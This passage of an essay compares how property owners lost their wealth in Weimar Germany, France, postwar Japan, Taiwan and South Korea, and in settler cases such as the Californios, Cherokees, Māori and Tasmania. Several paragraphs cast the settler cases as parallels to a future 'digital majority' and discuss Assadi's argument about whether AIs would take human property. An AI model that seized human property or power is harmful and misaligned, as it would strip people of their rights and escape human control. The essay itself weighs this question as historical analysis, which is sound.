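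Rajan and Zingales extend their argument about skilled owners to creditors. Holding most financial assets takes no skill, so a government that defaults on its bonds loses only its reputation, and a government that needs money will target the holders of these assets first.

#### The creditors' campaign

German creditors challenged their losses as soon as the currency was stable. On 28 November 1923 the supreme court ruled that a borrower could not clear a mortgage with worthless marks, because this violated good faith. The government considered banning any revaluation of old debts, and in January 1924 the judges' association warned that courts might refuse to apply such a ban. In February the government compromised by setting old mortgages at 15% of their original value. It also suspended payments on its own debt.

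Creditors' associations, whose best-known leader was a judge named Georg Best, demanded much more. The German National People's Party, the main conservative party, promised to help them and did well in both elections of 1924. It joined the government in January 1925. But it also represented farmers and industrialists, who would have to pay if old debts regained their value, and it settled for far less than it had promised. The laws of July 1925 set these rates:

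| Claim | Share of original value restored |
|---|---|
| Mortgage | 25% |
| Industrial bond | 15%, plus a claim on profits worth up to 10% for long-standing holders |
| Savings-bank deposit | Usually at least 12.5% |
| Government bond held since before July 1920 | 12.5%, repaid by lottery over 30 years |
| Government bond bought later | 2.5%, with no interest until Germany had settled its reparations |

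A widow who had lent 20,000 marks on a mortgage could therefore expect 5,000, but the borrower did not have to repay it until 1932. If she had put the same money into war loans, she would get 2,500 sometime in the next 30 years. If she had sold her bonds in 1921 to buy food, she would get nothing. Creditors whose borrowers had repaid them in nearly worthless marks before 15 June 1922 mostly got nothing more.

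Best's supporters tried to force a referendum in 1926, the year of the vote on the princes' property. The government blocked it, arguing that only the president could call a referendum on the budget. A new party for defrauded savers won 1.6% of the vote and two seats in 1928. The creditors' campaign had at least raised the revaluation rate on mortgages from 15% to 25%. Creditors did worst when they had lent to the state, which also wrote the law.

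### France

France had an unusually large class of rentiers. Piketty, Postel-Vinay and Rosenthal (2013) studied inheritance records in Paris and defined a rentier as someone who died with less wealth than their inheritance would have been worth if they had kept and invested all of it. Between 1872 and 1927, about 10% of Parisians were rentiers in this sense, and they owned 70% of the city's wealth.

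Such a class can last for generations if the return on wealth is higher than economic growth. Suppose a family had a million francs that earned 4% a year, in an economy growing at 2%. The family could spend 20,000 francs a year and reinvest the other 20,000, and its fortune would grow as fast as the economy without anyone in the family working.

Piketty, Postel-Vinay and Rosenthal report in *Wealth Concentration in a Developing Economy* that aristocratic fortunes in Paris declined after the middle of the nineteenth century while industrial and financial ones grew, and that wealth became more concentrated until the First World War, after which concentration fell abruptly.

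Inflation destroyed nearly all the value of French rentiers' bonds, as it had in Germany, but through a series of smaller inflations over decades instead of a single one over eight years. French savers also lost money in 1918, when the Bolsheviks repudiated Russia's foreign debt, much of which the savers had bought with their own government's encouragement. Prices in France rose more than fivefold between 1914 and 1928. Raymond Poincaré, a conservative prime minister whom savers trusted, stopped the inflation in 1926. He wanted to restore the franc's old value, but in 1928 he fixed it at a fifth of its pre-war gold content. Inflation returned during and after the Second World War, and by 1950 prices were about 100 times as high as in 1913. A French bond bought in 1913 and still outstanding in 1950 had lost about 99% of its purchasing power.

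Owning a building did not necessarily protect a landlord from inflation. France froze many rents during the First World War and controlled them for decades afterwards. A flat is a real asset, but if the law fixes its rent while prices rise, the rent buys less and less, just as a bond's interest does.

Taxes may have mattered more than any of this. Piketty, Postel-Vinay and Rosenthal (2017), in *The End of the Rentiers*, followed individual Paris fortunes from 1842 to 1957. They concluded that the real innovation in reducing inequality was the progressive taxes on income and inheritance that France introduced after 1914 in response to the wars and other shocks. After a shock, heirs can start to rebuild a fortune, but a progressive tax slows rebuilding every year. The top income tax rate rose from 2% at the start of the First World War to 50% in 1920 and 72% in 1925. Piketty estimates that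 annual inheritances were worth 20 to 25% of national income before 1914 and less than 5% around 1950.

In *A Capital's Capital*, Postel-Vinay and Rosenthal used the bequests of almost 800,000 Parisians and found that inequality declined only slowly between 1807 and 1977. People who lived entirely on inherited wealth became much rarer, but large fortunes did not disappear.

### Keynes on the rentier

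The British economist John Maynard Keynes published *A Tract on Monetary Reform* in December 1923, just after the German mark collapsed. He called inflation unjust because it robbed people who had saved and trusted the currency. But he also thought no society could let old debts grow forever. At 5% interest, an unpaid debt grows about 130-fold in a century. If creditors' claims accumulated like this, he argued, everyone else would end up working for them, so states had always needed some way to reduce debts. Keynes thought a one-off tax on wealth would be more rational than inflation, although he doubted any government would try it on a large scale. He also warned that people who insisted on the letter of every contract made revolution more likely.

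By 1936 his argument had changed. In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* he predicted the "euthanasia of the rentier", meaning that within a generation or two capital would become so plentiful that it would earn almost nothing. A rentier with £100,000 would receive £5,000 a year at 5% interest but only £1,000 at 1%. Unlike the German creditors, he would keep his wealth, but he could no longer live on the interest. Keynes stressed that the change would be gradual and need no revolution.

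Rentier societies have not disappeared, at least not for good. Piketty and colleagues argue in their 2013 paper that returns on wealth will probably exceed growth again in this century and bring these societies back.

### Japan

In 1946 Japan imposed a one-off wealth tax with a top rate of 90% and passed a law to buy out its landlords. At the time, tenants worked about 46% of the farmland and commonly paid half or more of their crop in rent. Under the reform, as described in *A Taste of Communists' Own Medicine* (Chiang, Fan and Hsu, 2025), a landlord who lived in the village could keep one hectare of rented land, or more in Hokkaido, and had to sell the rest. An absentee landlord had to sell everything. The government bought this land and sold it to the tenants who already farmed it. An elected commission ran the process in each village, with five seats for tenants, three for landlords and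 two for farmers who owned their land. About 38% of Japan's farmland changed hands, most of it in 1948 and 1949.

The government set the price of a rice field in yen, at 40 times its 1945 rent. That could have been a decent price in 1945, but Chiang and colleagues report inflation of more than 610% in 1946 and 100% in 1947, which together would have multiplied prices about fourteenfold. A landlord who received 1,000 yen at the end of 1947 could buy what 70 yen had bought two years earlier, and most landlords were paid even later. By one often-quoted comparison, a tenth of a hectare of rice land was worth more than 3,000 packets of cigarettes in 1939, but the compensation for it in 1948 would buy 13 packets.

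Japan's new constitution, in force from 1947, required "just compensation" for property the state took. Landlords sued, arguing that the payments for their land did not meet this standard. In 1953 the Supreme Court ruled against them, holding that just compensation meant a reasonable amount under the economic conditions of the time and did not have to match the market price. The landlords had an entrenched guarantee and courts willing to hear them, but the guarantee did not specify who would bear the losses from inflation.

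### Taiwan

Taiwan's Chinese Nationalist government, which had fled to the island in 1949 after losing the civil war to the Communists, studied Japan's land reform before designing its own. Liao and Chu (2015), in *A Middle-of-the-Road Land Reform*, report that a delegation visited Japan in spring 1952 and saw that inflation had left small landlords struggling. Taiwan therefore decided to pay landlords mainly in bonds payable in rice or sweet potatoes instead of money. An article in the government magazine *Taiwan Review* later contrasted these bonds with Japan's payments, which it considered close to confiscation.

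The 1953 law was the last of three steps. In 1949 the government had capped rents at 37.5% of the crop, and in 1951 it began selling public land, most of which had belonged to Japanese companies. Under the new law, a landlord could keep about three hectares of average rice land or six of dry land. The government paid 2.5 times the annual crop for any land above that limit. According to Taiwan Today, landlords got 70% of the payment in ten-year commodity bonds at 4% interest and the rest in shares of state companies.

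How good this price was depends on the comparison. Chiang and colleagues estimate it at about 32% of market value. They had no land prices for 1953, so they used a 1927 figure of 6.6 times the annual crop and adjusted it for better harvests. But by 1953 the rent cap had made rented land a much worse investment, and everyone knew that the government was about to buy it. In May 1953 the premier, Chen Cheng, told colleagues that some landlords would sell for as little as 1.5 times the annual crop, according to cabinet minutes that Liao and Chu reproduce. By that standard the official price was generous, but the government itself had pushed the market price down, so landlords could fairly object to the comparison.

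The commodity bonds kept pace with food prices but paid low interest. Banks charged about 12% after inflation in these years, and informal lenders about 27%. At a 12% discount rate, a bond with a face value of 100 was worth about 70 when the government issued it. For a landlord who needed money badly enough to borrow at 27%, it was worth little more than 40, which is still several times what the Japanese landlords got.

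#### What the shares were worth

The shares were in four companies that made cement, paper, and industrial and farm products. The cabinet agreed to value the companies low so that landlords would accept the shares, but Chiang and colleagues describe both the shares and the bonds as overvalued. They add that ordinary holders had trouble selling them because Taiwan had no public market for either. Kim and Wang (2024) call the shares undervalued in *Land Reform in Taiwan, 1950-1961* and note that members of the local elite soon acquired them.

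Both descriptions could be right for different holders. Taiwan Today reported in the 1960s that shares in Taiwan Cement sold for twice their face value and paid dividends of nearly 25% a year. Taiwan Cement was the most successful of the four companies, and the magazine presented the government's view. Still, a landlord who could afford to keep cement shares did very well. A poorer one who had to sell in the first year or two probably got much less than face value, and the later gain went to the buyer.

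#### Which landlords lost the land

Taiwan's landlords also got the reform scaled back. The usual account is that they were too weak to resist, because the Nationalists came from the mainland and owed them nothing, and the army had killed thousands of Taiwanese after an uprising in 1947. But Liao and Chu found that landlords lobbied hard through the provincial assembly and had an advocate in the cabinet. The provincial government's first draft would have taken about 210,000 chia of land (a chia is slightly less than a hectare). The cabinet raised the amount that landlords could keep from two chia to three and extended this allowance to absentee landlords. After further exemptions, the state took about 140,000 chia, or 56% of privately owned rented land. Chen told the cabinet that the aim was to give tenants land, not to overthrow the landlords.

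The landlords who won these concessions were mostly individual owners with good connections. Only 14% of individual landlords lost any land. Families who owned plots jointly, often through inheritance, at first had no right to keep any land, and the final law made exceptions only for owners such as widows, orphans and disabled people who depended on the rent. Kim and Wang report that about 87,000 joint owners lost nearly 100,000 chia, an average of little more than one chia each. The law also exempted farmland inside city plans. Officials interpreted this generously, and in the port of Kaohsiung the exempt area rose from 179 chia to 888. As the cities grew, some owners made more from this land than they had lost in the countryside.

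### South Korea

Tenants worked about two-thirds of South Korea's farmland in 1945. Land that had belonged to Japanese owners was redistributed first. Chiang and colleagues estimate that this land, redistributed by 1948, made up 29.6% of all tenanted land. A 1949 law, amended in early 1950, then applied to Korean landlords. A farming household could keep up to three chungbo (about three hectares) that it worked itself. The state bought land above that limit and nearly all rented-out land for 1.5 times the annual crop, which it promised to pay over five years. Many landlords had already sold privately to their tenants because they expected worse terms from the state.

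North Korea invaded in June 1950, just as the reform was getting under way, and prices in the South rose more than tenfold in three years. The landlords' bonds promised the value of a fixed quantity of rice, which should have given them some protection from inflation. But the government paid in money and converted the rice at an official price far below the market price. If a landlord was due the value of 20 bags of rice a year and the official price was a third of the market price, the payment would buy fewer than seven bags. The government also fell years behind on its payments, and if prices doubled while the landlord waited, the payment would buy fewer than four. Many landlords sold their bonds for well under half their face value.

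Taiwan's and South Korea's bonds both promised an amount of food. But Taiwan had no war on its territory and honoured the link to crops, while South Korea's government controlled the price it used to calculate its debts.

| | Japan | Taiwan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What an owner could keep** | 1 hectare of rented land, or none for absentees | About 3 hectares of average rice land | About 3 hectares, if the owner farmed it |
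| **Price of rice land** | 40 times the 1945 rent | 2.5 times the annual crop | 1.5 times the annual crop |
| **Payment** | Fixed sums in yen | Bonds in rice or sweet potatoes, and company shares | Bonds in rice, paid in won at an official price |
| **Farmland transferred** | 38% | About 16% under the 1953 law, 24% with public land | Roughly 15% from Korean landlords, plus Japanese-owned land |

### Landlords who became industrialists

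Taiwan's government hoped that the shares it gave landlords as compensation would turn them into industrialists. Koo Chen-fu, the general manager of Taiwan Cement, and Lin Po-shou, its first chairman after privatization, did come from great landowning families, but those families already had capital and experience because they had been prominent in business under Japanese rule. The typical former landlord held a few hundred shares and had no say in running the company. Kim and Wang cite research showing that members of the pre-war elite, rather than landlords compensated with shares, dominated the boards of the privatized companies after 1954.

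South Korea's landlords could use their bonds at face value to buy factories that the state had confiscated from the Japanese. This most benefited people with cash, since a merchant who bought a bond for 30% of its face value could put the full value toward a factory. Many bonds ended up with such buyers. The landowning families who did succeed in industry had often started before the reform. The Kims of Kochang had founded a textile company in 1919, and the founder of Samsung, a landowner's son, had used his inheritance to open a rice mill in 1936. Like the British landowners who sold early, they had moved into other assets while land still fetched a good price.

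Japanese landlords had little to start a business with, because their compensation bought so little. Those who fared best tended to own property the reform did not cover, such as a sake brewery or a forest. The Honma family of Sakata, probably the largest landlords in the country, lost more than a thousand hectares and in 1947 turned their villa into an art museum.

### How the type of asset decided the loss

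Three German families who were equally rich in 1914 could have ended up with very different wealth, even though they lived under the same governments and had the same votes. Suppose each was worth 100,000 marks. The first put everything into war loans, the second lent it on mortgages, and the third owned a farm worth 200,000 with a mortgage of 100,000. After the laws of 1925, the first family had a claim to 12,500 marks and the second to 25,000. The third family's debt fell to 25,000, so if the farm kept its real value, the family was left with 175,000.

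Farmland would have been the wrong choice in Japan, where the state targeted landlords' rented fields. But there too the rules distinguished between kinds of owners. Working farmers could keep more land than people who lived on rents, and absentee owners could keep none. This fits Rajan and Zingales's view that property is hardest to defend when the owner contributes nothing to running it. Taiwan provides some evidence on how much landlords had contributed. Kim and Wang found that breaking up private estates after 1953 had no effect on rice yields, and concluded that land reform mostly hadn't caused Taiwan's agricultural boom. Their result also means that losing the landlords did not hurt output in Taiwan, unlike in Zimbabwe, because the same tenants went on farming the same fields.

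For the same reason, none of these governments had to send soldiers to clear the farms. An official could transfer a field by changing an entry in a register, and inflation did not require even that. Landlords still had reason to fear force, though. An American army occupied Japan, and Taiwanese landlords remembered the killings of 1947. They also knew that the Communists on the mainland were taking land without payment and killing many landlords, which made a low price easier to accept.

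### Political weakness or war

The German evidence only partly supports the view that these owners lost because they had become politically weak. Creditors had millions of votes and courts on their side, and they still recovered only a fraction of their money. But other property owners were better organized. Industrialists and farmers resisted taxes that might have balanced the budget, and taxpayers who paid late could settle their bills in marks that had lost most of their value. Much of the fight was between property owners who were debtors and those who were creditors, and the debtors had more influence over the parties that both groups voted for.

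Britain's experience suggests that war finance did not make German creditors' losses unavoidable. Britain came out of the war with a debt larger than its annual national income, and Germany's was not clearly larger relative to its economy. Britain had also just adopted mass suffrage. Yet it taxed heavily and kept paying its bondholders, who gained when prices fell in the 1920s. Their first major loss came in 1932, when the government persuaded most holders of its largest war loan to accept 3.5% interest instead of 5%. Germany had lost the war, owed reparations and had governments that feared a revolution if they cut spending. War debt put creditors at risk in both countries, but defeat and weak government did most to ruin those in Germany.

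The French case suggests that war could also force the rentiers' own political allies to tax them heavily. The parliament that raised the top rate of income tax to 50% in 1920 had one of the most conservative majorities in the country's modern history. But it had to rebuild the ruined north-east and service huge debts, and German reparations were not arriving.

The case for outside force is strongest in Japan. Landlords still had many allies in parliament in 1945, and the first reform bill would have let them keep about five hectares of rented land. The American occupation authorities rejected this as too weak, and the second law lowered the limit to one hectare. Chiang and colleagues cite the sociologist Ronald Dore's view that the reform would have been far harder to carry out without the occupation. In Taiwan, outside events explain why there was a reform at all, since the Nationalists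 believed they had lost the mainland by failing to win over the peasants. The landlords' political strength then affected how much land the state took and from whom. If weakness had made no difference, there would be no obvious reason for joint owners to have lost so much more than individual owners.

The occupation of Japan ended in 1952, and conservatives governed the country for decades, but they never tried to give the land back. In 1965, after years of lobbying, former landlords received about 145 billion yen in interest-free bonds as a consolation. By then the new owners greatly outnumbered them. In the average locality that Chiang and colleagues studied, 49% of households had received land, and places where more households received land voted more conservative in 1955. The effect was small, about 1.5 percentage points for a typical difference between localities. The former tenants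 now had property to protect, and they supported the parties that the landlords might have hoped would return the land. Gratitude for the reform probably doesn't explain the shift, because the Socialists had also backed the reform and had led the government during part of it, yet they lost votes in these places.

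## Case histories: landowners outnumbered by newcomers

In California, the Cherokee country, New Zealand and Tasmania, settlers arrived with better weapons and more capital, and within a few decades they far outnumbered the landowners. In Taiwan and Zimbabwe, by contrast, the tenants and voters who took over the land had already lived alongside its owners. The four settler cases are the closest human parallels to a digital majority, because the population and the technology changed together. Three of the four landowning groups had treaties that protected their land, but all four lost most of it.

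### The Californios

The Californios were the roughly 10,000 Spanish-speaking people who lived in California before the United States seized it from Mexico in 1846. Mexican governors had granted about 750 tracts, most of them cattle ranches and some as large as 48,000 acres. Much of this land had belonged to Catholic missions, which had occupied it at the expense of Indigenous Californians.

In the 1848 Treaty of Guadalupe Hidalgo, which ended the Mexican-American War, the United States promised to protect Mexican property. But workers had just found gold in California. *Anarchy, Property Rights, and Violence* (Clay 2005) reports that California's population, excluding most Indigenous people, rose from 15,000 in mid-1848 to 265,000 in mid-1852. Spanish-speakers made up 15% of the population by 1850 and 4% by 1870, according to the National Park Service's *A History of Mexican Americans in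 California*.

The California Land Act of 1851 required everyone who held land under a Spanish or Mexican grant to prove it to a three-person commission within two years. Either the owner or the government could appeal to the federal courts. Land became public if nobody claimed it or the claim failed. Clay and Troesken (2020), in *Ranchos and the Politics of Land Claims*, traced the 813 claims that owners filed. The commission confirmed 65% of those it heard. The district courts confirmed 89% of those that reached them, and the Supreme Court confirmed 48% of the 92 it decided. About 80% of claimants eventually received a patent, the document that made their ownership final, but it took 17 years on average.

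#### How an owner with a valid title lost the land

A typical ranch near Los Angeles had 18,000 acres and 2,000 cattle, and the tax assessor valued it at about $14,500. Its owner might pay a lawyer $1,000 to argue the claim before the commission and $300 for an appeal, plus the cost of a survey and witnesses. Suppose the total was $2,000. Ranchers had little cash, and loans in California typically cost 2 to 4% a month. At 3% a month, an owner who borrowed $2,000 and repaid nothing would owe about $11,800 after five years, the average time a claim spent in litigation. An owner could avoid borrowing by hiring a lawyer who took a share of the land, usually a quarter, instead of cash.

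In the early 1860s a drought killed much of the cattle, and the assessed value of such a ranch fell to about $7,000, but the debt did not fall. By 1864 more than 85% of property owners in Los Angeles were behind on their taxes, although the tax on a typical ranch was less than $200 a year. An owner in this position could lose the ranch to a lender even if every court had upheld the title.

Squatters made this worse, because they occupied land that might otherwise have earned money to pay the lawyers. They were betting that the owner's claim would fail, in which case federal law would let them buy up to 160 acres each at $1.25 an acre. Owners could sue to remove them, but one owner paid $500 to eject two squatters, and in one district court that Clay studied, owners lost 10 of 47 cases. In Santa Cruz County an owner faced a jury made up entirely of Squatters' League members. Even a court victory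 might not help. In 1861, after the Supreme Court had upheld the title to the Chabolla grant, squatters with a cannon scared off the sheriff's posse and then marched through San Jose.

#### Whether the law was to blame

Many historians have followed Leonard Pitt's *The Decline of the Californios* (1966) in describing the Land Act as a tool for taking Mexican land. Clay and Troesken argue that the act was less hostile than that. Many grants broke Mexican law in some way, and owners had marked their boundaries on rough sketches that often showed twice the area of the grant. If Congress had confirmed every claim, owners with overlapping claims would have sued each other, and the squatters might have rebelled. In New Mexico, which the United States acquired in the same war, Congress decided the claims itself. Claimants there received patents for only about 24% of the land they claimed, and the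 process took decades longer than in California.

The judges were also fairly lenient. Curry (2016) notes in *Northern California* that the commission and the northern district court accepted grants that lacked the legislative approval Mexican law required, and let witnesses fill gaps in the paperwork. But the act put the burden of proof on the owners, and government lawyers filed 417 of the 549 appeals. Congress's Judiciary Committee considered limiting government appeals against claims of less than 640 acres, which would have spared the smallest owners much of the cost, but decided against it in case the land contained minerals.

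The confirmation rate measures whether titles survived, not whether Californio families kept their land. By the time the commission began work, non-Mexicans owned 42% of the claims, some through their own grants and others by purchase. This may partly explain why the law treated claimants as well as it did. Clay, in *Property Rights and Institutions*, found that the act was the best available compromise between the federal government, Americans who owned land grants, and the American settlers and squatters who wanted land. Californios were not among the parties Clay lists, but they held the same kind of title as the American owners, so Congress could hardly protect those owners without giving Californios some protection too.

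Better evidence on families comes from partition suits, in which co-owners asked a court to divide a ranch. Clay and Troesken found records for five ranches, mostly from the 1860s, and the original families still held large shares. Members of the Abila family had 71% of one ranch in 1867 and 40% of another in 1866. The records probably overrepresent families that kept land, although Clay and Troesken see no reason to think these ranches unusual. A family that had lost its whole ranch to a single lender would not have appeared in a partition suit. The records also mostly stop before the 1870s, when the railway brought another wave of settlers to the south.

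A few families did very well. Manuel Dominguez spent more than $20,000 to secure the patent to Rancho San Pedro, near Los Angeles, and received it in 1858, early enough to borrow or sell on good terms. In 1885 six Dominguez daughters divided more than 22,000 acres. But Hughes (1975), in *The Case of San Diego, 1846-1856*, found that San Diego's Californios were already close to penniless when the Americans arrived, after years of Indigenous attacks on their ranches. Some of the decline that historians blame on American law had therefore happened under Mexico. The rest seems to have been caused less by the law itself than by the cost of using it, which landowners borrowed to cover at interest rates that few ranches could have paid.

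### The Cherokees

The Cherokees lived where Georgia, Alabama, Tennessee and North Carolina now meet, on land that treaties with the United States guaranteed to them. The nation owned the land in common, while individuals owned their houses, fields and livestock. *Indian Removal and the Cherokee Cases* (Crepelle, 2025) describes how closely they came to resemble their white neighbours. By the early 1800s they had a European-style farm economy, and some of them owned Black slaves. Sequoya, a Cherokee, created a writing system for their language in 1821, and within a few years a larger share of Cherokees than of their white neighbours could read. In 1827 they adopted a constitution with a legislature, an executive and courts.

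Georgia took the Cherokee constitution as a threat because a nation that adopted one evidently meant to stay. Under the Compact of 1802, Georgia had given up its claims to what became Alabama and Mississippi, and in return the federal government had promised to end all tribal land rights inside Georgia. From 1828 Georgia declared Cherokee law void, claimed the gold mines on Cherokee land, and barred Indigenous people from testifying against white people, so a Cherokee farmer robbed by a white settler could not give evidence about it in court.

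In 1830 Congress passed the Indian Removal Act, which let President Andrew Jackson offer tribes land west of the Mississippi in exchange for their own. The House vote was 102 to 97. The Cherokees sued Georgia, but in 1831 the Supreme Court ruled that it could not hear the case because they were not a foreign nation. The next case reached the Court only because Georgia had jailed two white missionaries, Samuel Worcester and Elizur Butler, for living among the Cherokees without a state licence. The Court ruled in *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832) that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land.

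Georgia ignored the ruling and kept the missionaries in prison, and Jackson did nothing to enforce it. That year the state gave out Cherokee land to its citizens by lottery. Winners could resell their plots at once, but Bleakley and Ferrie note that Georgia could not evict the Cherokees until 1838, about six years later, partly because they kept fighting in the courts.

In December 1835 a small faction with no authority from the Cherokee government signed the Treaty of New Echota, which exchanged all the nation's eastern land for $5 million and land in what is now Oklahoma. Nearly the whole nation signed a protest, but the Senate ratified the treaty by a single vote. Although the treaty was formally a compensated transfer, 7,000 soldiers arrived in May 1838 and drove people from their homes into camps. About a quarter of the Cherokees died during the removal. The Removal Act had promised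 that the new land would be theirs forever, but from 1898 Congress broke it up into individual plots, and white buyers soon acquired many of them.

#### Whether removal was irrational for the United States

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi argues that AIs would avoid taking human property for fear of undermining their own. The removal of the Cherokees appears to contradict this, but Assadi considers it a mistake. President Thomas Jefferson had wanted the tribes to take up modern farming, which needs less land than hunting, and give up the land they no longer needed. Assadi says this was working well with the Cherokees until Jackson broke the deal, out of racism and because the government lacked the police to keep settlers out. Other tribes then had less reason to trust American offers, which made later wars more costly.

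Jefferson's policy was fairly similar to Jackson's. Jefferson was already proposing in 1803 to move eastern tribes across the Mississippi, and the Compact of 1802 also dates from his presidency. Treuer, in *The Ethnic Cleansing of Native Americans*, adds that Jefferson suggested luring Native Americans into debt so that they would have to sell land. Settlers were already breaking treaties before Jackson's presidency, and according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Indian Removal Act*, the federal government had generally done little to make them comply. Jefferson's plan also had a flaw, because farming and written law made the Cherokees better at holding on to their remaining land. They became farmers, as he had hoped, but after giving up a large part of their territory they refused to sell any more.

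The financial case is closer. Treuer's review of the historian Claudio Saunt's *Unworthy Republic* reports that the federal government spent $75 million on removing the eastern tribes in the 1830s and received nearly $80 million from selling their land, a gain of only about $5 million. A policy that obtained most of the same land without soldiers would have been much more profitable, so Assadi may be right about the treasury. But private citizens gained more than the treasury did. By the 1840s the land was producing 160 million pounds of cotton, 16% of the national crop, mostly for slaveholders and the New York investors who financed them. Georgians who won land in the state's lotteries paid an average of seven cents an acre, according to the New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Land Lottery System*. Removal was a very good deal for these people because taxpayers elsewhere paid much of the cost.

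The damage to trust is harder to find. The best candidate is the war with the Seminoles of Florida from 1835 to 1842, which cost about $30 million, as much as the federal government usually spent in a year. But the Seminoles were resisting their own removal, and would have had reason to fight even if the United States had kept its word to the Cherokees. Tribes further west went on signing treaties until Congress ended the practice in 1871. They may have signed without trusting the government at all, since the alternative was often a war they expected to lose. White investors, whose alarm would have hurt the country most, do not seem to have worried that they might be next. In an interview, Lee and Saunt discuss how northern and foreign financiers speculated eagerly in the tribes' land.

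Gray and Jenkins (2023) give Assadi some support on a different point. They show that the Removal Act passed only because Jackson pressed Congress hard. They argue that slaveholders' demand for land might have driven the tribes west eventually, but that how and when it happened depended on politics. A different president might have let the Cherokees stay longer, but he would have had to send troops against Georgia's voters, year after year, to protect people who could not vote.

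The Cherokees would have lost most of their land even under the policy that Assadi considers rational. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview with Filan, Assadi suggests that a tribe of modern farmers might have needed 10% of its land, and describes Jefferson's plan as a semi-coerced sale of the rest.

### The Māori

In 1840 about 2,000 Europeans lived in New Zealand among perhaps 80,000 Māori. That year more than 500 Māori chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi with Britain. The English text gave Britain sovereignty and guaranteed the Māori undisturbed possession of their land for as long as they wished to keep it. The Māori text, which most of the chiefs signed, let them keep their chieftainship and gave Britain a more limited right to govern.

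The treaty also gave the Crown the first right to buy any land the Māori wanted to sell, which in practice kept other buyers out. In 1848 the Crown paid the Ngāi Tahu people £2,000 for about 20 million acres of the South Island. It promised them generous reserves but set aside about 6,400 acres. By the end of the 1850s settlers outnumbered the Māori. War broke out in 1860 after the government tried to complete a disputed purchase. During the fighting the government confiscated over 3 million acres, some of them from people who had not fought against it. It later returned or paid for part of this land.

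The Native Land Court, which began work in 1865, eventually transferred more land than the confiscations had. Kin groups held Māori land in common, and no individual could sell it. The court converted this customary ownership into titles that British law recognized. At first it usually named no more than ten people as owners of each block. The rest of the group regarded them as trustees, but the law treated them as full owners who could sell. After 1873 the court listed every owner, and each could sell a separate share.

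Suppose 50 people owned a block and none of them wanted it sold. Any one of them could ask the court to decide who owned it, and the others then had to attend or risk losing their rights. Hearings could last for weeks in a distant town, where the owners lived on credit from shopkeepers who often worked with land buyers. The owners also had to pay for a survey. A buyer could offer cash to whichever of the 50 was deepest in debt, then to the next, and then ask the court to separate the purchased shares into their own block. The remaining owners would then have to pay for another survey.

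| Year | Land in Māori ownership |
|---|---|
| 1840 | Nearly all of New Zealand's 66 million acres |
| 1860 | About 21 million acres |
| 1891 | About 11 million acres |
| 1920 | Under 5 million acres |

The Californios lost land because it cost so much to prove an old title. The Māori faced similar costs, but their new titles also made the land easier to lose. Collective ownership had given them de facto power, since a buyer had to persuade a whole community, and the court took that power away. In 1877 New Zealand's chief justice called the treaty "a simple nullity" insofar as it had tried to transfer sovereignty, and for a century owners could not rely on it in court. Parliament created a tribunal to hear treaty complaints in 1975 and ten years later allowed it to hear complaints dating back to 1840. Ngāi Tahu received a settlement worth NZ$170 million in 1998, a century and a half after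 the sale.

### Tasmania

Several thousand Aboriginal people lived in Tasmania when British settlers arrived in 1803. Britain signed no treaty with them and treated the island as Crown land. In the 1820s sheep farmers spread across the grasslands where Aboriginal people hunted, and the two sides fought a war that killed about 200 colonists and several times as many Aboriginal people. By the mid-1830s the government had moved most of the survivors, about 200 people, to a settlement on Flinders Island. Only 47 were still alive when it closed in 1847. Thousands of Tasmanians today descend from Aboriginal women who lived with seal hunters on nearby islands, and from a few others who escaped exile, but the original owners and their heirs lost all their land.

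Assadi regards Tasmania as the most plausible case in which taking everything was rational for the conquerors. The technological gap was enormous after some 12,000 years of isolation, and Assadi says the British could not have negotiated because there were no Tasmanian authorities. But the lack of a treaty was at least partly Britain's choice. George Arthur, the governor during the war, later called it a "fatal error" that the colony had not made a treaty at the start. The government's agent, George Augustus Robinson, persuaded most of the survivors to leave by talking with them band by band, and apparently promised some of them that they could return.

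The colonists also had little use for the Aboriginal Tasmanians as workers, because thousands of convicts sent by Britain herded the sheep and built the roads in return for food and lodging. A group that owns something valuable is in great danger when newcomers can get all the labour they need elsewhere.

### Aztec nobles and allied cities

Spain's conquest of Mexico shows that a large technological gap does not always lead to total expropriation. Hernán Cortés captured the Aztec capital in 1521 with about a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of Indigenous allies, many of them from the city-state of Tlaxcala. In 1526 Cortés gave Isabel Moctezuma, a daughter of the Aztec emperor, a permanent right to tribute from the town of Tacuba. Her family married into the Spanish nobility, and its heirs drew pensions from the Mexican treasury until the 1930s. Other Indigenous nobles kept estates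 and governed their towns under Spanish supervision. Tlaxcala kept its own government and much of its land. Spain placed most towns under private Spanish lords but exempted Tlaxcala.

In the interview with Filan, Assadi says the Spaniards kept the old rulers because doing so made the territory easier to run. A few thousand Spaniards, most of whom did not speak the local languages, were trying to tax and govern millions of people. The nobles already knew who owed what, and villagers were used to obeying them. Allied cities also supplied soldiers. In 1591 Spain sent 400 Tlaxcalan families to settle its dangerous northern frontier and exempted them from tribute as a reward. The British later had similar reasons to keep India's princes.

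These owners also had better access to justice than the Californios later had. From 1592 a special court in Mexico City heard Indigenous people's cases, and a small tax on Indigenous households paid for its lawyers, so ordinary litigants did not have to mortgage their land to defend it in court.

Indigenous nobles became less useful to Spain once it had its own officials, and their protection weakened. Epidemics killed perhaps nine-tenths of central Mexico's Indigenous population within a century. The nobles lost the workers and tribute that had made them rich, while Spanish ranchers moved onto land that now looked empty, including some of Tlaxcala's, despite royal orders to stay out.

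### Guarantees, courts and force on the ground

| | Californios | Cherokees | Māori | Aboriginal Tasmanians | Aztec nobles and Tlaxcala |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Guarantee** | 1848 treaty | Several treaties | 1840 treaty | None | Royal grants |
| **Access to courts** | Full, but slow and expensive | Supreme Court; could not testify against white people in Georgia | Through a court that made land easier to sell | None in practice | Good, with cheap lawyers from 1592 |
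| **Shared legal system** | Yes, with many Americans holding similar grants | No, a separate nation | Only after the court converted their titles | No | Largely, under the Spanish Crown |
| **Usefulness to newcomers** | Little after the gold rush | Little | Food and trade at first, then little | Almost none | High at first |
| **Enforcement on the ground** | Weak against squatters | None, then troops to remove them | Weak, and the government was the main buyer | Soldiers and settlers drove them out | Uneven |

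The Cherokees had treaties, a written constitution and a Supreme Court ruling in their favour, yet they lost their land sooner than the Māori, who had no comparable victory in court. The Cherokees' legal rights did not protect them because officials elected by Georgia's settlers controlled the area. California had the same problem on a smaller scale, since a sheriff depended on a posse of local men who might well have been squatters themselves. Legal rights did give owners more time, which they could use if they had money. The Dominguez family got its patent and kept its land, but few others could afford to wait.

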